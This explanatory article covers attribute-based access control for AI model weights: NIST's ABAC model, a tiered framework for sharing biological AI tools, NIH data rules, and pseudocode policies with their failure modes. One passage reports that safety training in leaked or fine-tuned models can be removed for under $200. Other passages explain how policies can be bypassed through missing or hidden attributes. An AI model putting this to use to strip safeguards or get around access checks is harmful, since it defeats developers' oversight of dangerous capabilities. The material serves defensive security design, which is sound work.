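# Attribute-based access control for AI model weights and the verification of requesters

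## What attribute-based access control is, and why model weights are a hard case

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) is a method of deciding who may do what with a digital resource. The system compares recorded facts about the person, the resource and the circumstances with written rules, instead of looking the person up on a list. The US standards institute NIST gives the example of a hospital rule that lets every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. A nurse practitioner who joins the department can open those records immediately, without anyone editing the rule.

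AI developers face a harder version of the hospital's problem. University researchers ask for the weights of trained models, but the developer has never heard of most of these researchers and has to decide based on facts that other organisations vouch for.

### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they help determine how the model turns an input into an output. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), a law on the most powerful models, defines a "model weight" similarly. The architecture, a far smaller description, specifies how the numbers fit together. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, put the weights of the leading models of the time at terabytes and cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for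 Google's Gemini Ultra.

Someone who obtains the finished weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, they then need only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the holder might infer it from them anyway.

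Most oversight of a model runs on the developer's machines, where staff can log requests, filter answers, close accounts and send a fix to every user at once. They can do none of this to a copy of the weights on somebody else's hardware. The model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests is copied with the weights, but it can be removed cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper on graded access, cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another team did something similar to a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further. Keeping the weights private is therefore not a complete defence, though the paper notes that removing safety training is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public.

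Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, this can block harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, but it may weaken useful abilities.

People who hold a copy of a model's weights can do as they like with it, which makes copies both risky and useful to researchers. Researchers can study the model's internals, adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and run it without sending sensitive data to another company. Without good uses like these, the developer could refuse everyone and would need no access rules.

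### The definition

NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), the usual reference for ABAC, defines it as a method that grants or denies a request by testing attributes of the subject, attributes of the object and environment conditions against a set of policies. The subject is the requester, who may be a person or a piece of software acting for a person or organisation. The object is the protected asset, here the weight files. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "employer = University X" or "risk level = 3". Environment conditions, such as the time, the requester's location and the current level of threat, are not attributes of the subject or the object.

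In the body of the guide, Hu and colleagues give an action no attributes; it takes one value from a fixed set, such as read, edit, copy or execute. Summaries of ABAC often add "attributes of the action" as a fourth ingredient, and the guide's own abstract comes close to doing so. The rule still has to mention the action, and for weights it matters a great deal which one it is. Permission to *execute* a model lets a requester put questions to it, while permission to *copy* it gives them everything described above.

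The scheme also depends on who can change the attributes. Hu and colleagues insist that people must not be able to alter their own clearance or change an object's attributes to gain access. A researcher who could relabel a model from level 3 to level 1 would not need to get around the rules.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a postdoctoral chemist asks to download a model that its developer has labelled risk level 3. The developer's rule, invented for this example, lets university research staff with safety training in the past year download models up to level 2 and use level 3 models on the developer's servers. (What each kind of requester ought to receive is the subject of the next section.)

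Hu and colleagues divide the work among four components. Before anyone requests access, the developer's staff write and test the rule at the *policy administration point* and store it there in a form that a machine can apply, often in a dedicated rule language.

The chemist's request then reaches the *policy enforcement point*, the component that controls access to the files, which forwards it to the *policy decision point* for a decision. The *policy information point* supplies the facts needed to apply the rule: her employment from the university, her training date from a course record, and the model's risk level from the developer's catalogue. She is research staff and her training is recent, but the model is at level 3 and the action is a download, so the decision point denies the request and the enforcement point withholds the files. If she now asks to use the same model on the developer's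 servers, the decision point approves the request based on the same facts about her.

These components can run in different places. For example, one organisation can run a central decision service while others enforce its decisions locally. The system can also fetch and store attributes before a request, which saves time but means that a decision may rest on outdated information. Someone must also keep a record of requests. Hu and colleagues warn that accountability can be lost if the system decides based on attributes and never ties the request to a particular user.

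### Five hundred researchers at eighty universities

Older methods work well for the chemist but run into trouble when there are many users. For example, a developer might want to serve 500 researchers at 80 universities, with ten of them changing jobs each month.

With an access control list, the developer writes down the 500 names. Each asset needs its own list, so five models mean 2,500 entries. The developer checks each researcher against its policy once, when adding the name, and the approval stands until somebody reports a change. Universities have no particular reason to tell an AI company that a postdoc has left. After a year without reports, up to 120 of the 500 names on each list would belong to people who no longer hold the post for which the developer approved them. Hu and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which users accumulate permissions when nobody removes the old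 ones.

Role-based access control replaces the names with a role, such as "approved academic", and attaches permissions to that role. This reduces five lists to one set of role assignments, but someone still has to assign the role to 500 people and later remove it, and a single role cannot represent several conditions. If access depends on which university has signed an agreement, whether the person is staff or a doctoral student, and whether their training is current, covering every combination takes 80 × 2 × 2 = 320 roles for 500 people. Practitioners call this "role explosion". The developer can avoid it by checking the conditions by hand before assigning one broad role, but that check again happens only once and goes out of date.

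Under ABAC, the developer writes one rule and the universities supply the facts about their researchers. When a researcher leaves and the university updates its record, the researcher's next request fails without any action by the developer. A new postdoc can qualify on her first day. Hu and colleagues list this ability to serve people the asset's owner did not know in advance among the method's main benefits, and it is the strongest reason to consider ABAC for academic access.

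However, much of the work has moved to the universities. All eighty must keep their records current. They must also mean the same thing by "research staff", or the developer must maintain a table of equivalents for visiting scholars, emeritus professors and similar categories. The developer now has to trust every university, whereas with a list it would vouch for each entry itself. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that security under ABAC depends partly on the bodies that issue the attributes.

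ABAC also makes it harder to see who could obtain a file, which matters more for weights than for most files. An access list shows this at a glance, whereas an ABAC system may have to simulate a request for every known user, and a developer that relies on outside universities does not have the names to simulate. Hu and colleagues do not recommend ABAC for every problem, and say that its cost may exceed its benefits in the long run. They also point out that lists and roles are, in a way, special cases of ABAC, since names and roles are both attributes. A developer can therefore require both current university status and a place on a short list of named people, which is less convenient but lets it know exactly who is eligible.

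### Four questions that are easy to confuse

When the chemist logs in through her university and the download page opens, the system has relied on answers to four questions. Any one of those answers can be wrong even if the other three are right.

| Question | Name | How the answer can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this? | Identity proofing | The checker accepts a forged passport |
| Is this the same person as before? | Authentication | A thief logs in with the chemist's password |
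| Is the stated fact true now? | Attribute verification | The university's directory still lists the chemist, who left in June |
| Does the fact justify access? | Policy | The rule admits all university staff, whether or not they do research |

Different standards cover different rows. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) treat identity proofing, authentication and federation, in which one organisation relies on another's login, as separate matters. Hu and colleagues concentrate on the policy and assume that each requester already has a trustworthy identity. To deal with doubts about whether attributes are true, they suggest attaching a measure of confidence to each one, which could combine trust in the issuer, the age of the information and how often someone validates it. A rule could then, for example, accept a weakly supported attribute for hosted use but refuse it for a download.

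A passport check confirms a requester's name but not where they work. ABAC, by contrast, can operate without identifying anyone. For example, a university could confirm that a requester is on its research staff without giving the name. This protects the researcher's privacy, but if the developer later finds its weights on a public site, it will want to know whose copy it was.

### Where weights strain the method

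ABAC works well when people have to request access repeatedly. A nurse who leaves the cardiology department fails the check the next time she tries to open a record. She may have kept copies of a few files, but those show only particular patients' records at the time she copied them. The chemist who downloads a model has to pass the check only once. After that she runs it on her own hardware, where the developer has no enforcement point, so she can keep using it even if her university dismisses her the following week. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), a paper on controlling the use of distributed models, describes the same limit in protected hardware, where a fully working copy can leave the protected environment once the owner distributes the model, and access control alone does not address that.

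Removing model files from hosting sites is a significant barrier to casual misuse, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or reposted. RAND goes further and sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is publicly available. One careless recipient therefore undoes the checks on all the others, as Meta found when its LLaMA model leaked in 2023.

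Small individual risks add up quickly when many people receive the weights. If each of 500 recipients had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. At one in a hundred, it would be over 99 per cent. These rates are invented, and real recipients are not independent, since colleagues share servers and passwords. Still, a rule that picks out trustworthy people 99 times in 100 works well for a library but is inadequate for letting 500 people download a dangerous model.

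It is also unclear how well academic status identifies trustworthy people. In the hospital, the attribute nearly justifies access by itself, because a cardiology nurse needs cardiac records to do her job and the hospital that assigned her the job also supervises her. A university that confirms a chemist's employment does not confirm that she has a use for the model, that her laboratory's computers are secure, or that she would refuse a friend who asked for a copy. Many careful researchers have no university post, and some people with one are careless. The measures of attribute quality that Hu and colleagues propose help establish whether a statement about a requester is true, but whether a true statement predicts good conduct is a separate, empirical question.

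A developer that hosts the model can watch how the chemist uses it and stop serving her if it misjudged her. But if she is going to download the weights, the developer has to judge her correctly beforehand, using indirect evidence.

### Employees and outside requesters

The developer's own staff also need access to weights. California's law does not distinguish them from outside requesters here, and requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". But a developer has very different means of controlling its own staff. It issues their attributes itself, and can interview, monitor and dismiss them. It can also often have them work through interfaces that resist copying, since, as RAND observes, most uses of weights do not require free read access to the whole set.

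*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for defending against the most capable state attackers. It sorts staff into five sensitivity levels and vets them with methods ranging from baseline checks to verified interviews with the person and with referees. Operations on the weights of the most sensitive models need approval from two people, at least one of whom must hold the highest level. The weights sit in isolated enclaves that run only tested and signed code, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough for this threat or whether governments would have to help.

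A developer can apply few of these measures to a chemist at a university. It cannot put her under surveillance or interview her referees in depth, and if she downloads the weights, the enclave and the limit on outgoing data no longer apply. It has to rely on her university's statement, any agreement she signs, and its own choice of what to give her.

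## Choosing what each kind of requester may receive

How much a developer needs to know about an outside researcher depends on what it chooses to give them. The developer does better to label the model first, according to the harm someone could do with it, then choose a form of access, and only then decide what a requester has to prove. If it starts by asking whom to trust, it will probably end up with one class of approved academics who get the same access to every model, which is too strict for some models and too lax for others.

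### Four forms of access

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum, from systems that a company keeps for its own use to the public release of weights, data and code. Between these extremes, a developer can offer an outside requester hosted queries, hosted fine-tuning, use inside a protected environment or a weight download. Each of these leaves the developer with less control than the one before.

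With hosted queries, the requester sends inputs to a model on the host's machines and gets outputs back, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets her software send the requests. The host can log and screen everything she sends. Several experts cited in Carter and Butchello's (2026) report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, thought that even counting a user's queries could expose unusual behaviour.

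In hosted fine-tuning, the requester supplies data and the host trains the model further on it. The requester never sees the weights but can change how the model behaves and even undo its safety training, so the host has to check the training data and the retrained model as well as the queries.

In a protected environment, the requester can work on the weights but cannot take them out. She can run her own code on the model and examine its internals, which an ordinary API does not allow. Some medical data programmes already work this way. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* describes investigators who must do their analysis in a "trusted research environment" and may remove only the results. One US national laboratory in Carter and Butchello's case studies is stricter. Outsiders must come to the building and work under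 direct supervision to use the systems that feed its experimental data back into AI models.

Once a requester has downloaded the weights, the developer's only protection is the agreement the requester signed, which is weak protection. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Medical repositories have a similar problem, since they often lack the staff and legal tools to enforce their terms, and temporarily suspending a user's access is unlikely to deter misuse.

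Withholding the weights does not help much if the developer publishes everything else. Carter and Butchello note that a competent user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model. If the code and data are public, withholding the weights protects the model only when the people the developer is worried about cannot afford the training.

A developer can also offer different forms of access to different people. Google DeepMind, for example, lets anyone query AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, but reserves the weights for academic and other non-commercial users.

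### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

Carter and Butchello give the most complete scheme for matching models, forms of access and requesters. It covers biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to make predictions or design things such as new proteins. They sort the tools into four risk levels and compare access to the full model (code, training data and weights) with hosted access through an API.

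| Risk level | Carter and Butchello's example | Who may receive the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | All users | All users |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus common in gene therapy that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
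| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data on their variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Three of the eight cells require no checks. Two require the requester to be identifiable and to belong to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. Another two require a reason, and only downloading a level 4 model requires a specific project. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels, so most requesters should face few or no checks.

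The conditions on sharing a model further also tighten at higher levels. An open-source licence may suit level 1. At level 2, the recipient may share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid further sharing, and the developer might require recipients to sign it rather than click to accept it.

The developer assigns a level by judging how far someone could misuse the tool, for example to make a virus more harmful or to get a dangerous sequence past DNA suppliers' screening. Three features can raise the level: new experimental data in training or validation, designs unlike anything documented in nature, and the ability to generalise across many organisms. Breadth alone does not determine the level, since the general sequence model is below the specialised virus designer in the table.

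The levels are the weakest part of the scheme. Assigning them properly requires people who understand how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, and many developers have no access to them. Most of the organisations in the case studies had judged their own risks ad hoc. Mistaking a level 2 model for a level 1 model is also more serious than it looks, because the developer is then allowed to publish the weights to everyone and cannot take them back.

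Carter and Butchello first studied six cases, interviewing developers and funders who had restricted, or considered restricting, access to biological tools or data. They then interviewed 15 people about an early version of the framework and took comments on a full draft at an online workshop in September 2025. They describe their guidance as "not prescriptive" and expect developers to adapt it. The framework therefore rests on informed opinion, and nobody has yet shown that its checks keep out the people they are meant to keep out or that four levels are the right number.

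### Why hosted access needs weaker proof

In the table, hosted access at each level from 2 upwards has the same requirements as a download one level lower. Carter and Butchello justify these lighter requirements on the grounds that the host can still watch how people use the model, keep the built-in safeguards in place and refuse outputs.

Screening requesters less strictly for hosted access than for downloads assumes that monitoring stops some misuse. For a rough calculation, suppose monitoring stops a fraction *m* of the people who would misuse a hosted model before they get what they want, and nothing stops those who have downloaded it. For the same number of successful misuses, the host can then admit 1/(1 − *m*) times as many bad requesters as a download scheme can. That is five times as many if monitoring stops four out of five, and twice as many if it stops half. If monitoring stops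 nobody, the number is the same, and hosting doesn't justify less strict screening.

No one has good figures for *m*, and Carter and Butchello say that many of the monitoring methods are underdeveloped. Biological models make the host's task harder. A chatbot can be trained to decline a dangerous request, but according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), biological models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on outside controls. A host also cannot recall an output once it has sent it. If a single answer from a level 4 model could do serious damage, cutting off the user the next day would help little, and the host would be wise to ask for the same proof as for a download.

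### Two models and the attributes they require

Suppose a university researcher in gene therapy wants to use the virus designer at level 3. For hosted access, the developer needs a working contact address and her affiliation, both of which her university can confirm. For a download, the developer also needs stronger proof of her identity, some evidence that she belongs to the scientific community, and her reason for wanting the tool. The university's staff directory doesn't list her reason, so she has to state it, and someone at the developer has to judge whether it makes sense.

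A virologist who asks for the pathogen model at level 4 must meet those same conditions even to use it through an API. To download it, he must also have a specific project that requires it, which a funder or a colleague at his institution could confirm. Unlike employment, this attribute connects one requester with one model and should lapse when the project ends. His university therefore cannot issue it once and let him use it everywhere.

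Under this framework, the chemist from the earlier example would still get hosted use of a level 3 model through her university post. Her developer's invented rule barred her from downloading the model, but this framework could allow it if she had a good reason and passed the additional checks. Academic status alone would never be enough for a download above level 2.

Applying the scheme to general-purpose models takes more care, because the same model can help with a school essay and with work on a pathogen. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* uses three tiers instead. In its tiers, open weights suit models meant for learning, research models may have open or gated weights, and the most capable models have no publicly downloadable weights, with access only for vetted organisations and purposes.

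### Restrictions that weights inherit from their training data

A model that is harmless in itself can still be restricted, because its weights may contain traces of its training data. *Transformer models in genomics* warns that genomic models may memorise patterns from individuals' DNA, and that an attacker can recover fragments of the training data by probing the model. A weaker attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If the dataset covers patients with a rare disease, that could disclose a diagnosis. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* therefore advises laboratories to treat trained weights as sensitive derived data.

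The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which controls access to large collections of human genomic data, has a rule that addresses this concern. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies generative models that researchers develop with this data, including their parameters, as "Data Derivatives", which fall under the same agreement as the data. Researchers whom NIH has cleared to use the data, called Approved Users, may continue training such models if NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also Approved Users, and they may not keep it after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project.

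In an access system, "Approved User" is an attribute issued by NIH, and academic standing does not replace it. The rule applies regardless of the model's potential for misuse. A protein predictor at level 1 would be open to everyone under Carter and Butchello's table, but if it were a generative model and its developers had trained it on controlled NIH data, they could share it only with approved collaborators. The developer therefore needs a second label on each model, for the terms attached to its data, and must apply the stricter one. Hosting the model does not clearly solve the problem, since NIH forbids sharing "the model, including model parameters" without saying whether outside queries count as sharing, and some attacks need only the model's outputs.

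NIH meant the rule to be temporary. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH describes the rule as a pause and asks researchers how to stop models from leaking genomic data. A broader draft policy on controlled-access data followed in December 2025, and *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes, still listed it as under consideration in November 2026. The pause on sharing models therefore appears to remain in force. In the draft, NIH (2025) says that a repository that only asks users to register does not count as controlled access. It would have to review each request in advance and authenticate the requester's identity, among other things.

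Such rules can conflict with the reasons for publishing a model. *Transformer models in genomics* warns about memorisation but still regards open release as a precondition for clinical use, because independent groups cannot otherwise audit a model. *Regulating genome language models* suggests certifying each model and adding technical protection before release. This seems reasonable, but it depends on tests that can show what the weights have memorised.

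Data can also make a model dangerous to the public. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises a proposal in *Science* by Bloomfield and colleagues for five "Biosecurity Data Levels". These would mainly restrict new data linking a pathogen's genes to traits such as transmissibility. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the protein model ESM3 as evidence that this could work, because it performed substantially worse on virus-related tasks when trained without viral proteins. A developer that leaves out such data may be able to assign its model a lower risk level and release it more freely.

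### The dispute over download and hosting

Many scientists object to hosting as the default. A reviewer who can only query a model cannot check how it works. A host can change the model or switch it off, and then nobody can repeat experiments that used it. Researchers who want to adapt the model can do only what the host's fine-tuning service allows. Most scientific journals and many funders expect open data and tools. One national laboratory in Carter and Butchello's case studies found very few journals that would accept results from its restricted model of epidemics.

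*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader distribution of power among the benefits of open release. Access checks weaken at least outside scrutiny and the distribution of power, because a developer that approves each requester also chooses who may examine its claims. Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions and to disadvantage researchers in poorer countries. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation.

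The economic benefits are harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national GDPs in the long run, but they acknowledge that few studies measure the effect of open-weight models.

Restrictions may also achieve little if a similar model is already public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests judging a release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have kept little of that knowledge from anyone. However, a long series of releases can add up to a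 large increase in risk even if each adds almost none beyond the one before.

Supporters of hosting reply that nobody can predict what a released model will become. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that open models help safety research and decentralise power, but notes that it is still unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour after realistic tampering. Özcan and colleagues report that even well-meaning users can damage a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Hosting can also reach more people than a download, because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to set up the model.

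The case for open release depends largely on the model and the task. It is strong for level 1 tools, since checks would take time and exclude people for almost no gain in safety. At higher risk levels, the developer can ask what the research requires. Someone who wants predictions can use an API, and someone who studies the model's internals may be able to work in a protected environment, but a reviewer who has to reproduce a result independently may need the weights themselves. Carter and Butchello say that developers should accept reproducibility and peer review as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. If the risk level is in doubt, it makes sense to host the model first, because the developer can release the weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out.

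This advice assumes that someone will pay for the hosting. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, says that these committees reward open code and weights and that most would not count a managed release as a meaningful contribution. The laboratory would also have to maintain the service for years. Carter and Butchello want funders to give free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. Without that help, a small laboratory with a level 3 model may have to choose between publishing the weights and sharing nothing.

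## Writing the access policy

Once a developer has decided who should receive a model, it has to write that decision as rules a machine can apply. The decision usually starts as a sentence, such as "academic researchers may download this model for approved projects". A decision point cannot resolve what this sentence leaves open case by case, as a person could, so the developer has to specify whether doctoral students and visiting scholars count as academic researchers, who approves projects, and whether "this model" includes later versions.

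A decision point can check that an approved project exists and that the requester belongs to it, but not what she will do with the weights afterwards. The word "for" therefore cannot become a rule, and the restriction on use belongs in the agreement she signs.

### Defining the attributes

To write the rule for the virus designer at risk level 3 from the previous section, the developer writes down the permitted values, the issuer and the maximum age for each fact the rule will test. The maximum age is how old a record may be before the system stops relying on it. The entries below are illustrative.

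| Attribute | Permitted values | Issuer | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | Research staff, doctoral student, visiting scholar, alumnus, other | Partner university | 7 days |
| Sponsor | A named member of research staff | The same university | 7 days |
| Identity check | Basic, strong | Identity-proofing service that the developer accepts | 1 year |
| Project approval | Project's members, models and end date | Developer's access committee | Read at each request |
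| Standing | Clear, suspended | Developer | Read at each request |
| Confirmation | Model that the requester has personally confirmed | Developer's login service | 10 minutes |

The issuer column keeps policy writers from forgetting to name an issuer in a rule. Under OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard for writing access rules, a rule that does not name an issuer accepts the attribute from any issuer. A rule that asks only for "affiliation = research staff" would therefore accept that attribute from a company's personnel department as readily as from a university, if the system let it into the request.

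With a short maximum age, the developer learns of changes sooner but depends on every university's server being available. In the earlier example, ten of 500 researchers change jobs each month. With a seven-day limit, at most two or three people who have left would still have a usable record at any one time, compared with up to 30 with a 90-day limit. Both figures assume that the universities update their records promptly.

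### The rule in pseudocode and as a formula

With these definitions, the developer can write the policy as two rules that share most of their conditions.

```
SHARED CONDITIONS
    action is "download" and model is "virus designer"
    and an approved project lists this requester and this model,
        and has not ended
    and identity check is "strong"
    and standing is "clear"
    and the requester has confirmed this download

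RULE researcher
    permit if the shared conditions hold
    and affiliation is "research staff" or "doctoral student"

RULE visitor
    permit if the shared conditions hold
    and affiliation is "visiting scholar"
    and the sponsor is on the research staff of the same university
        and belongs to the same project
    duty: a second person at the developer approves

Every record must come from its listed issuer and be within its maximum age.
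Duty on every permit: log the requester, model version and time.
Otherwise deny.
```

The same policy as a Boolean formula, in which ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or", is:

permit = D ∧ P ∧ I ∧ S ∧ C ∧ (R ∨ (V ∧ H))

D is true if the request is to download this model. P, I, S and C stand for the conditions on the project, identity check, standing and confirmation. R is true for research staff and doctoral students, V for visiting scholars, and H (for host) if a visiting scholar has a suitable sponsor. The formula leaves out the duties because they are actions to take after a decision and have no truth value.

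### Six requests

Six people and programs now ask to download the model. A dash means that the decision point has no usable record.

| Requester | Project | Identity | Standing | Confirmation | Affiliation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permit and log |
| Former student with a university email address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |
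| Visiting scholar with a sponsor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a visitor | Permit after second approval, and log |
| Researcher whose affiliation record is 40 days old | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Deny until a new record arrives |
| Software agent acting for an approved researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Deny |
| Employee of the developer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Deny |

For the staff member, the decision point first matches the action and the model. It then finds her name on the committee's list for a project that covers the virus designer and has not ended. The proofing service checked her identity four months ago, the developer has not suspended her, and she confirmed the download two minutes ago. Her university's record, fetched yesterday, lists her as research staff. All conditions hold, so the decision point returns a permit with the duty to log it.

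The former student fails only one test, because his university now records him as an alumnus. He joined the project during his doctorate and is still on the committee's list. A rule that tested his email address would have admitted him. OASIS uses such a rule as its introductory example, which lets anyone with an address at a certain company perform any action on any resource. The example illustrates the notation well enough, but a working email address is poor evidence that someone still holds a research post.

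The visiting scholar's own record is not enough to approve her request, so the decision point also has to look up her sponsor and check that he is still on the university's research staff and belongs to the same project. If he leaves, her next request fails even though nothing about her has changed.

The researcher with the old record may well still hold her post, so the system treats the record as missing rather than false. It sends the university a query for a new record, then evaluates her request again. If the university confirms her post, she gets the model a few moments later.

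The developer's employee does not meet this rule, though she may be entitled to the weights under another policy. Her affiliation is not issued by a partner university, and she does not belong to an approved outside project. If the rule had not named the issuer, her employer's statement that she is research staff would have met the affiliation condition. The developer should handle her request under its internal policy, which has the stricter controls described in the first section, so that staff cannot use the outside researchers' route to get an uncontrolled copy.

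The agent's request fails because the researcher has not confirmed the download herself. The policy requires her own confirmation because of how people can withhold information, as explained later in this section.

### Default denial and conflicting rules

The last line of the pseudocode, "otherwise deny", covers every request that the writer did not foresee. Without it, the outcome depends on how the enforcement point handles the decision point's result, which in OASIS's model can be Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if no rule matched, or Indeterminate if an error prevented an answer. Some web servers treat NotApplicable as permission, which OASIS strongly advises against in open systems. A file's address can often be written in several equivalent ways, and such a server could release the file if a request used a form of the address that the rule protecting it did not match.

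Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose the developer adds a rule that denies all downloads while it investigates a leak. One rule now permits the staff member's request and another denies it. A *combining algorithm* resolves the conflict, and OASIS defines several.

| Algorithm | One rule permits, another denies | One rule permits, the denying rule fails with an error | No rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
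| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable | Whichever comes first | Permit or Indeterminate, depending on the order | NotApplicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |

Under deny-unless-permit, a single permit outweighs any number of denials, so despite the rule's cautious name, the researcher would get the model in the middle of the investigation. Its advantage is that it always returns either Permit or Deny. Deny-overrides enforces the ban but can return other results, which the enforcement point may not be able to handle.

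The developer can put its rules in a policy that uses deny-overrides, and put that policy inside an outer one that uses deny-unless-permit. OASIS recommends deny-unless-permit for the top level. If the leak rule fails with an error, the inner policy returns Indeterminate and the outer policy turns this into Deny.

Under deny-overrides, the effect of an error depends on what the failed rule could have returned. If the visitor rule fails while the researcher rule permits the request, the result is still Permit, because the visitor rule could only have added another permit. A failure in the leak rule prevents a permit, because that rule could have returned Deny.

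### Missing attributes

An attribute may be missing because a university's server is down, because the record is too old, or because the requester chose not to release it. OASIS lets the policy writer mark an attribute as one that must be present. If it is marked, its absence produces Indeterminate, and the decision point may list the missing attributes. The enforcement point can then fetch the missing records and resubmit the request, as it did for the researcher with the 40-day-old record. If it is not marked, the decision point receives an empty set of values and continues evaluating the rule.

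Either choice is safe in a rule that permits access. An empty affiliation does not equal "research staff", so the rule does not apply and the system denies the request by default. The only drawback is that nobody learns why the request failed.

In a rule that denies access, the choice of whether an attribute must be present can have serious consequences. Suppose the developer had written "deny if standing is suspended" instead of requiring a clear standing, and had made the attribute optional. If the database of suspensions were unavailable, the empty value would not equal "suspended", so the rule would not apply and a suspended researcher could download the model. The 2026 draft makes this mistake easier because writers no longer have to state whether each attribute must be present, and the draft assumes that it need not be if they leave this out. A developer that converts old policies should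 state the choice explicitly in every rule that denies access.

Listing the missing attributes helps honest requesters, but it also reveals which facts a dishonest requester would need to fake. OASIS therefore allows a decision point to withhold the list. For weights, it seems sensible to send the details to the enforcement point and show the requester only a general message with a contact address.

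### Duties attached to a permit

A permit may come with a duty, which OASIS calls an obligation. The enforcement point must refuse access unless it understands the obligation and can carry it out. If the obligation is to log the download and the developer's log is full or offline, the staff member cannot download the model, even though she meets every condition. OASIS also defines "advice", which an enforcement point may ignore. Logging for weight downloads should be an obligation, because without a log entry the developer would be unable to say who has a copy.

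The draft defines no standard duties, so the people who write the policy and those who build the enforcement point have to agree on what "log" or "second approval" means. They also have to place each duty carefully, because under permit-overrides the decision point may stop at the first rule that permits a request. If a doctoral student at one university is also a visiting scholar at another, she may satisfy both rules, and whether she needs a second approval could depend on which rule the system tries first. Deny-overrides avoids this because the decision point evaluates all the rules before it permits anything. A duty that applies to everyone, such as logging, belongs on the whole policy.

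The developer can treat second approval as a condition instead. An approver signs off before the decision, and the rule tests that approval like any other attribute. This makes it easy to check that the approver and the requester are different people. OASIS's *Two XACML Committee Specifications approved* announced a separate specification on this kind of "separation of duties" for the previous version of its rule language. A later section on enforcement covers how the approval works in practice.

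### Why withholding information must never increase access

A requester often controls which facts about her reach the decision point. She may choose which university account to log in with, or use a privacy setting to hide part of her record. If hiding a fact can turn a denial into a permit, she can get around the policy without forging anything.

Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, used the term "attribute-hiding attack" for gaining access by withholding information about oneself, and believed they were the first to identify it. In their example, company A lets its workers read confidential files unless they also work for a competitor, company B. If someone who works for both can suppress the record of her job at B, the system treats her as an ordinary employee of A and lets her read the files. An AI developer that denies access to model weights to people with a second job at a particular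 firm would face the same problem.

*Monotonicity* rules out such attacks. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) informally defines a policy as monotonic if removing information from a request never leads to a better decision. If *q* is the complete set of records about a request and *q*′ is any part of it, a monotonic policy that permits *q*′ must also permit *q*.

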